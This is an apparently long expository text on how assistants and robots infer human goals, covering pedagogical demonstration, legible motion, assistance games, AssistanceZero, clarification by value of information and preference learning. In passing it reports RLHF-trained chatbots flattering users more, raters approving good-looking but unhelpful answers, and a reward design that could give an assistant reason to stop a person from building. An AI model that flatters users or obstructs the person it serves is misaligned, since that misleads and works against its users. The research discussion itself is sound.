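A pragmatic observer who sees the demonstrator step left is over 99.9% sure that he wants the lift, because a demonstrator who wanted the stairs would almost never step that way. Ho and colleagues prove that, in a layout like this one, the demonstrator prefers the more revealing route even if the observer will see him arrive.

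This formula ignores effort. A later version, from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, adds the demonstrator's interest in teaching to his ordinary reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{show}} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,\big[b_{t+1}(g) - b_t(g)\big]$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the probability that a literal observer assigns to the true goal at time $t$, and $\kappa$ is how much the demonstrator cares about that probability. In the lobby, a step to the left raises it from 0.50 to 0.88, which earns a bonus of $0.38\kappa$. If the step required an extra pace, with a penalty of one unit, he would take it only if $\kappa$ were above about 2.6.

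The 2016 paper tested whether people behave like demonstrators. In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals in a grid. Some just collected the reward, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, people could choose a last step that revealed the goal more or less clearly. Those showing a partner took the more revealing step in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those just collecting the reward. The people showing a partner also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model didn't predict.

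In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points, and a partner would have to learn which. People who were showing the partner which colours were safe visited several safe colours and went back and forth between them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which takes no account of teaching, learned the rewards better from their routes than from the others'. So a demonstrator can help an observer who doesn't realise they are being taught.

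Going back and forth only took these participants extra time. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile, so showing a partner something could lower their score. Green tiles could throw a player over the next tile, and did so either usually or only occasionally. Players who had to show a partner how well the green tiles worked jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. A risky jump is a good signal only if the partner can reason that nobody would try it without expecting it to work, so the players seem to have relied on their partners' theory of mind.

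### Movements that are easy to read

Engineers use the same idea to make robots easier to understand. A robot's movement is *legible* if an observer can tell its goal early on. The most efficient movement often isn't legible. If a cup and a bottle stand side by side, a straight reach towards the cup looks much like a reach towards the bottle until the last moment. The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues had robot arms curve away from the object they weren't reaching for. People who worked alongside such an arm coordinated with it more smoothly, according to Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*.

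Persiani and Hellström extended legibility from arm movements to plans with many steps. They score a plan by how close it brings the observer to certainty about the true goal, and they can give early steps more weight. More legible plans were usually less efficient, and the program needed an explicit penalty to stop it from sacrificing too much efficiency. The program also has to use the observer's understanding of the robot, which may be wrong. For example, a detour that rules out a second door doesn't help an observer who doesn't know about that door.

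Animators also have to help viewers infer what characters want. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) animated a robot that wants to help a walking cube of cheese. If the cheese is already where it wants to be, a helpful robot should leave it alone, but that looks like indifference. When a program instead chose the robot's movements for their effect on a simulated viewer, the robot pushed the cheese towards its goal and then stepped back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to identify the characters' relationship correctly.

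The same program can animate a robot that looks helpful for half the film and then turns out to have been hostile all along. Anyone who can make an observer more confident of the true goal can also make her more confident of a false one. A pragmatic observer therefore has to assume that the person she is watching wants her to infer the true goal, which is reasonable between an assistant and its user but not between poker players.

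### Combining words with actions

Words can be more precise than movements, but they depend more on what two people both know or can see. *Show or Tell?* (2020) removed some of the visual information that a teacher and a learner shared, which impaired explanations far more than demonstrations. When explanations worked, they conveyed finer details than demonstrations did, such as the exact values of differently coloured circles.

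People often leave an instruction incomplete because the listener can see what they are doing. If somebody with full arms says "Can you hold that door?", they mean the door they are walking towards. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines the two kinds of evidence:

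1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the person and itself.
2. It picks a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a key. These are what the person might mention.
3. A language model estimates how likely someone is to express those actions in the words that the person used.
4. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the person's movements.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

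If $\pi_g$ is the joint plan for goal $g$, $\mathbf{a}$ the person's actions and $u$ the instruction, then

$$P(g \mid \mathbf{a}, u) \propto P(g)\,P(\mathbf{a} \mid \pi_g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)$$

Multiplying the likelihoods from two weak clues can produce strong evidence of a person's goal. Suppose a person wants one of four gems, each equally likely. Their instruction is nine times as likely if they want gem 1 or 2 as if they want 3 or 4, and their path is nine times as likely if they want gem 1 or 3 as if they want 2 or 4. Either clue alone gives gem 1 a probability of 45%, but together they give it 81%.

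The assistant has to leave its own actions out of this calculation. If it has been standing still and treats that as part of the person's plan, it will infer that the person's goal requires no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS picks the one that fits the person's path. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In a household task, the person lays out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each.

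| Evidence used | Probability given to the true gem | Length of the resulting plan, compared with CLIPS | Probability given to the true household goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 |

A random guess among four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone barely helped identify the goal in these puzzles. The researchers chose ambiguous puzzles, and the gap would be smaller with clearer movements. The 100 people who judged the same puzzles gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's answers correlated with theirs at 0.93 on the goal and 0.96 on how to help. GPT-4V scored 0.29, but it is a 2023 model and saw only a final picture and the instruction, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

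CLIPS assumes that the person has one plan for both themselves and the assistant, so it avoids endless reasoning about what each thinks the other is thinking. But it still goes through every goal on its list, as full inverse planning does.

### Settling the goal in one step

A single action can identify the goal if both sides expect it to be a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build a small structure together. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. Design A needs both new blocks at the side, while Design B needs one at the side and one on top. The person goes first.

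A person who wants A will put a block at the side. A person who wants B and is merely acting can start with either block, so half the time he will also put one at the side. If the robot's prior for A is $b$, then after it sees a block at the side, the posterior is

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 0.2, this is only one third. The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it, so he can't get design A either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove more generally that a robot that treats the person as merely acting can't become certain of his goal when his action is also among the best for another goal it considers possible, even if it assumes he never makes a mistake.

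Now suppose the person expects the robot to infer his goal from where he puts his block. If he wants B, he should put it on top, because that can't be mistaken for A. The robot can then infer A from a block at the side, whatever its prior. Neither placement takes the person extra effort.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a situation *action-separable* if every goal has its own signal in this way and the pair lose nothing by using it. They prove that one round of such reasoning then gives the best possible strategy for the whole assistance game. That strategy is usually intractable to compute, but here the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each partner has.

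The proof assumes an extremely rational person. In this example, someone who wants B prefers the top only because he imagines that the robot sometimes makes mistakes. With a prior of 0.1 for A and a fairly erratic imagined robot (its own $\beta$ is 1), the top is better by 0.2 points out of a possible 2. If the imagined robot is more reliable ($\beta = 5$), the advantage falls to 0.003 points, which no real person would notice. The researchers tested the method in calculations, not with people. Users would probably have to learn the signals.

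An action-separable situation also needs at least as many available actions as goals. A person with hundreds of possible goals doesn't have hundreds of equally good first movements to choose from, but he can say hundreds of different sentences, most of them with little effort.

### When nobody is teaching

A pragmatic observer can mistake an arbitrary choice for a deliberate signal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind would walk on the grass if they were teaching the robot that it is allowed, but would otherwise be equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. If the grass is initially as likely to be allowed as forbidden and the person uses the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, gives a probability of two thirds that the grass is forbidden.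 A robot that expects teaching is certain the grass is forbidden, and if the person wasn't teaching, it will be wrong one time in three.

The block-building example shows how much this can hurt performance. Suppose one person in five wants design A and the robot knows this. The table shows how often the pair build the right design.

| | Person is merely acting | Person is signalling |
|---|---|---|
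| Robot assumes that the person is merely acting | 80% | 80% |
| Robot assumes that the person is signalling | 60% | 100% |

The robot in the top row always builds B. The one in the bottom row builds A for everyone who puts a block at the side, including half of those who wanted B and weren't signalling. The bottom-row robot does better overall only if more than half of all users are signalling.

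Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the two partners share a reward, a robot that wrongly expects signals can never do better than a literal robot whose partner is signaling. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who is merely acting, so a robot that expects signals can't do better with that person. A person signals to a literal robot only when doing so helps, or at least does no harm, so the literal robot does at least as well with someone who signals as with someone who doesn't. The robot that expects signals is the best partner for someone who sends them, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal robot does. If a robot has no idea which kind of person it has, assuming that the person is merely acting is therefore the safer mistake.

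Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that treats its user's actions as signals at least gives the user a way to control the result. This helps someone who has learned how the robot works, but not a new user who doesn't know that the position of a block means anything.

Milli and Dragan also tested both assumptions on the routes that people had taken across the coloured tiles. As expected, a robot that assumed people were teaching did badly when they were merely acting. Surprisingly, it did no better than a literal robot when people were trying to teach. This was partly because only 70% of those people fitted the model of a demonstrator better than the model of a doer. In a simulated population with that mixture, the first robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. A fall of that size would still have left the first robot ahead,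 so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a more realistic mixed model of people didn't help, although the model predicted their actions much better. Milli and Dragan show that a model that is better at predicting actions can be worse at inferring goals. Their example depends on the observer having a wrong prior that an error in the model of behaviour happens to correct.

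People seem to handle this better than the robots did. In the 2020 study, Ho and colleagues showed the coloured-tile routes to new participants and told some of them that the person was trying to teach. Routes from people who were actually teaching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Telling participants that the person was teaching multiplied the odds by 1.14, with no clear sign of harm when this was false. But it raised their confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, about as much as actual teaching did. With the green jumping tiles, telling participants this made no difference to accuracy or confidence. These participants may have paid closer attention without doing the full recursive calculation, which would have helped them avoid most of its errors.

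### How infants recognise teaching

Outside the laboratory, people usually make it obvious when they are teaching. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists typical signs, such as making sure the learner is paying attention and slowing down or exaggerating parts of the action. An observer who waits for these signs doesn't have to guess whether someone is teaching.

Csibra and Gergely, who proposed the teleological stance, call their theory of this ability *natural pedagogy*. On their account, infants are prepared from the start to treat eye contact, baby talk and prompt responses to their own behaviour as signs that somebody has something to teach them, often something generally useful. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* proposes that infants understand actions in two separate ways. If somebody reaches for a cup, the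 infant takes the cup to be part of that person's goal, but if somebody points at it, the infant takes it to be what the person is communicating about. Neither interpretation requires the infant to think about what the other person expects her to think, so both take much less computation than the recursive model.

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Butler and Markman that shows the effect on older children. An adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. The children tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had done the same thing without addressing them, or by accident. Three-year-olds showed no such pattern.

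Critics doubt that any of this is specific to teaching. Eye contact and baby talk may just hold an infant's attention, which would help the infant learn from whatever came next. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that infants inherit only general tendencies to bond with people and learn from them, and that they learn how to be pupils from the people who teach them. The results with three-year-olds fit her view slightly better, although the task may have been too hard for them.

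Trusting a teacher has a drawback. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* reports that children rely more on a demonstration addressed to them than on their own observation of what works.

### When to ask

An answer to a question is plainly meant to inform, so the observer doesn't have to wonder whether it is a signal. But questions take up the other person's time. The *value of information* of a question is how much better the observer expects to do once she has the answer. She should ask if this is greater than the cost $c$ of asking:

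$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)] > c$$

Suppose a user tells an assistant to invite Sam to a meeting, and there are two Sams. Inviting the right Sam scores 1, inviting the wrong one scores 0, and asking which Sam subtracts 0.1.

- If the assistant is 70% sure which Sam the user means, acting at once is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9. It should ask.
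- If it is 95% sure, acting is worth 0.95, so it should act.
- If it is 70% sure but the user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.1, acting is worth 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. It should act and let the user correct it.
- If a wrong invitation would also reveal something confidential, at a cost of 2, acting is worth only 1 − 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.37. It should ask.

Many assistants instead ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty. That can waste the user's time, because the answer may not change what the assistant should do. If both Sams have to be at the meeting, it doesn't matter which one the user meant.

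*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models with an algorithm called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then suggests questions, imagines the user's answer under each interpretation, and estimates how much each question would improve the assistant's response. The assistant asks the best question only if doing so is worth more than acting without asking.

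In one test on ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's with GPT-5.4-mini, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and at higher reasoning settings they seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

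The other test involved cooking for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

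Both tests used simulated users, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves. A real user may find the third short question far more annoying than the first. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If there are four Sams and the assistant needs two answers to tell them apart, it may not ask the first question, even if asking both would be worthwhile.

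## Inferring rewards at the scale of a working assistant

An assistant can ask which Sam the user means because there are only two, but there is usually no such short list of things a user might want. An assistant with millions of users also can't learn each person's preferences from scratch. Standard chatbot training estimates what a large group of raters likes and applies that estimate to everyone, whereas an assistance game estimates what one person wants and revises the estimate as that person acts.

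### Fitting one reward to many raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a language model that can already write reasonable answers. They then do three things:

1. They have the model write several responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which is best.
2. They fit a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, so that its scores predict the raters' choices.
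3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with high scores.

The usual rule linking scores to choices is softmax choice with two options. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues, which learned a reward model from people's choices while learning to act. Some newer methods train the language model directly on such choices, without a separate reward model.

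Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a long one. The scores that best fit these choices differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of the short answer. Training then pushes the model towards short answers for everyone. The scores would be the same if the raters all shared a mild preference for the short answer instead of disagreeing.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much users lose by this pooling. They used 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot responses, about 46 per person, to train two versions of a small language model. One learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also learned a set of numbers for each rater. Two years later, 530 of the raters came back and talked to both versions, the original model, and a model that had only a written description of the rater, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two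 trained versions, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

Perhaps 46 ratings give little information about a person, or perhaps people's tastes had changed in two years. Pooled training can also pick up some differences between users, because people who ask similar questions may want similar answers. Both trained versions flattered users more than the original did, wrote longer responses and did more to form a relationship with them. People rewarded this in a short conversation, but they might not want it from an assistant they use every day.

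### Keeping a probability for each possibility

The assistant in an assistance game doesn't settle on one reward function. It starts with a prior over what the user cares about, $\theta$, and then repeats three operations:

1. It observes what the user does and updates the probability of each value of $\theta$ by Bayes' rule, using a model of how people with that $\theta$ behave.
2. For each action it could take, it estimates the reward now and later, averaged over the values of $\theta$ that are still possible.
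3. It takes the best action and observes the user's response.

In the example, the assistant starts with a probability of 30% that this user likes long answers. People who like long answers ask for more detail six times as often as others, so if she asks for more detail, the probability rises to 72%. The assistant should then give her a long answer, regardless of what most raters prefer. It gains nothing by fooling her, because its reward depends on what she wants, not on her rating. Laidlaw and colleagues regard this as a major advantage, since raters sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that look good.

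Updating the probabilities can be hard, but choosing the action is harder. Suppose an assistant is helping to build a house and is 60% sure that a ten-block wall belongs on the left of the plot and 40% sure that it belongs on the right. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Building on the left now would score 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points on average. If the assistant waits one turn and the person's next block reveals the correct side, the wall will score 10. To find out that waiting is better, the assistant has to work out what the person would do next under each goal, what it would believe after seeing that, and what it would then do. It has to repeat this for each later turn.

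This makes the assistant's problem a POMDP, like that of the student who couldn't see the far parking spot, except that the hidden part of the world is the user's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that the assistant's problem is equivalent to a POMDP if the user's way of acting is fixed. Because solving a POMDP exactly is intractable in general, earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

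### A building game with $10^{400}$ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person and the assistant can move, place a block or break one, but they can't talk to each other. They share a score, which rises by one point for each change that brings the grid closer to the person's hidden plan and falls by one for each change that takes it further away. The plans come from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some of them back for testing. The assistant can help dig out a foundation that the person has outlined while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

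Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that learns by trial and error without looking ahead. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but hardly helped when it couldn't. They think the rewards were too noisy, because the rewards depended partly on the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that changing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own changes helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

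Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant can't, because the result depends on what the person does next and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that takes in everything both players have done and produces four outputs:

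- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for each position in the grid, the probability that the finished house has each kind of block there;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The block probabilities make $10^{400}$ goals manageable. With 1,100 positions and ten possibilities for each, the network produces 11,000 numbers instead of a list of houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing any one block, but they don't capture which blocks tend to occur together. A roof that is equally likely to be all brick or all wood gets the same probabilities as one that mixes the two at random. The network partly compensates by recalculating the probabilities after every action, so seeing the person place one brick can change its prediction for the whole roof. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues'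 cooking assistant uses a similar simplification, with a separate probability for each preference, so 20 possible preferences need only 20 numbers.

AssistanceZero uses the four outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures one sample at a time:

1. It picks an assistant action that has a high estimated value, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
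2. It draws a reply by the person from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward for that pair of actions.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation that isn't yet in the tree, and uses the network's estimate of the reward to come from there.
5. It updates the value of every action on the way to that situation, and starts again from the top.

The estimated reward is

$$\hat R(h, a^{H}, a^{R}) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)\;\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

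where $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after the two imagined actions, and $\hat p$ is the network's prediction of the plan. Because the prediction uses $h'$, an imagined reply by the person also changes what the assistant believes about the house. That lets the search discover when waiting is worthwhile. After the search, the assistant favours the action it tried most often. Training then moves the network's recommendations towards the results of the search, and its predictions towards the real plan and the person's real actions. The network also needs a memory of past actions, and an assistant without one contributed nothing to the house.

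### A simulated builder to practise with

The assistant played far too many games to practise with real people, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They compared several models of a person with recordings of real players and measured prediction error as cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what people did.

| Simulated person | Prediction error, building alone | House finished after ten minutes |
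|---|---|---|
| PPO planner, approximately softmax choice | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners built much faster than people do and predicted human actions badly, which suggests caution in using softmax choice to model users. The imitator learned from only 18 recorded games by five people. It predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell well behind. Adding tree search kept its actions humanlike while directing them towards finishing the house. The researchers set the balance between imitation and search to match real people's speed.

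They tested AssistanceZero with the imitator and, after retraining, with the version that adds search:

| Simulated person | Assistant | Person's actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
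| Imitation with search | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitation with search | Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitation with search | Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The two weaker assistants in the lower half of the table correspond to an autocomplete tool and the first stage of training a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the full standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a rater could hardly judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. So AssistanceZero clearly beat imitation, but nobody has compared it with the full method in this game.

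Sixteen people then each built a house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

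AssistanceZero saves effort in some of the ways people seem to. It does most of its inference in advance, through training, and uses a simplified picture of the person's goal. During training it samples a few possible futures instead of considering them all, and it lets the person correct its mistakes. But the researchers also gave it help that no infant at the cabinet gets: a collection of typical goals, the right answer for every practice house, an exact rule for scoring each block, and a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection.

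An assistant that drafts emails has no such collection and no exact score. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using language models instead: one would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Kirk and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play each of their 530 participants. It ranked the four chatbots about right overall, but its predictions of a person's individual judgements were far less accurate than predictions based on that person's own earlier answers. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real users and brought up different topics from them. Newer models may be better at this, but practising with users who are too similar gives an assistant little incentive to learn how real users differ.

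### How fast a pair can learn to cooperate

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of performing well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first guarantees for efficient learning in a repeated assistance game. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees what they currently want, $\theta^{(t)}$, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. At first the person's actions mean nothing to the assistant, so the two have to develop a code while trying to earn rewards.

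The researchers measure their success by *assistance regret*:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the total actually earned. The target is a fraction $\alpha$ of the best total.

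With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, the new algorithms' regret grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, the regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

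The 63% comes from the number of possible codes. With ten possible wishes, and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. Each of the person's actions is like a button, and the assistant's response is what the button does. The person presses whichever button best serves the present wish, so an extra button is worth less if the others already cover most wishes. For problems with diminishing returns like this, known algorithms can efficiently get 63% of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless there are also efficient randomised algorithms for 3-SAT and the other problems in NP. This limit applies to the worst case; in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's action-separable games, the person and assistant can reach the best possible result in a single round.

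The guarantees assume that there are finitely many wishes and actions, and that the sequence of wishes is fixed before the game starts, so the assistant can't influence what the person wants. They also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant gets at most an occasional thumbs-up. The least realistic assumption is that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm and changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant can use any algorithm that adapts to change well enough.

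### Learning lasting preferences from conversation

Some wishes apply to hundreds of later tasks, so an assistant that learns them once doesn't have to infer them each time. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built a system called CLIPR that writes such preferences down as rules. Suppose a user asks for a drink with a sandwich, and the assistant could bring iced tea, water or coffee. CLIPR works as follows:

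1. A language model reads some example requests and notes what the options differ in, such as temperature or sweetness.
2. It asks the user about differences that the conversation hasn't settled.
3. It turns the answers into short rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. It applies the rules to new requests and tracks how often the user accepts its choices.
5. If its accuracy falls unexpectedly, it may ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well on earlier decisions.

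A user can read the rules, and a different language model can use them. The first tests of CLIPR used invented users with fixed preferences. In ambiguous kitchen tasks, it chose the preferred option 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no information about the user. In a task that involved putting away household objects, it scored only 48%, which was still the best of the methods tested.

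Thirty people then tried CLIPR and two other systems. On kitchen requests like those it had asked about, CLIPR was right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a system that kept the conversation but wrote no rules and 61% for one that learned from corrections. On less familiar requests, CLIPR and the system without rules did about equally well, at 87% and 85%. Participants found CLIPR less effort to use, and all but one agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately. Kirk and colleagues' participants likewise favoured assistants that ask people about their preferences over ones that infer them from chat history or demographic details.

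Other studies provide weaker evidence from real users, or none. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people chose a personalised reply over an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons. But the replies were tailored to invented people, so this doesn't measure how well the system understood the participants. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that learns a list of numbers for each user from weak signals in conversation. After about 270 turns with each of six simulated users, the similarity between two users' lists had a correlation of only 0.27 with the similarity between their preferences.

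CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same, but they often don't. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before an event they had planned, participants rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice.

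The researchers then tested whether language models detect such changes. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never mentions this. Each model received six months of simulated conversation and had to choose the reply that would suit the user now. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

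Poor memory doesn't explain all of this. On a set of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history, and neither did better with only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. But people can usually answer the questions. For 87% of a sample of 60, at least two of three people picked the intended new preference when they saw the old one and the conversation about the event.

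In the human data, more than four in five events caused no change of that size, so an assistant would usually be right to keep its old estimate of a person's preferences after an event. An event like a new job is still a reason for the assistant to be less certain, and perhaps to ask.

### Helping without inferring a reward

If rewards are so hard to infer, an assistant might do better to skip the inference and increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning what they are able to bring about. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) argues that people may act against their own goals, not know them or change them, and that an assistant pursuing a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. An empowering assistant needs no list of goals or theory of how people choose, and it should be useful to people who want quite different things.

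Myers and colleagues measure empowerment by the mutual information between the person's actions and later states of the world:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, I(a^{H}_t;\, s^{+} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $a^{H}_t$ is what the person does at time $t$, $s^{+}$ is a future state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. Suppose the man at the cabinet is equally likely to push his magazines forward, lay them on top or stand still. With the doors closed, pushing and standing still have the same result, so his action carries 0.92 bits of information about where the magazines end up. With the doors open, the three actions have different results, so his action carries 1.58 bits. An empowering assistant would open the doors without knowing what he wanted. It would open them even when he only wanted to use the top of the cabinet, whereas the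 infants in Leipzig mostly left them closed in that case.

To connect empowerment with what people want, Myers and colleagues prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over all the reward functions they might have, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter from softmax choice. Four times as much empowerment therefore doubles the minimum average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that someone in a kitchen is as likely to want the soup on the floor as in a bowl. It is also about an average over many possible people, and a particular user might gain nothing.

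Their algorithm trains networks to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's action, and rewards the assistant when the action makes a large difference. They tested it with simulated cooks in three kitchens from the video game Overcooked. The table gives the average reward:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
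| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three, but the reward-inference assistant was a weak baseline, since it never did much better than a random assistant. AssistanceZero would have been a stronger baseline.

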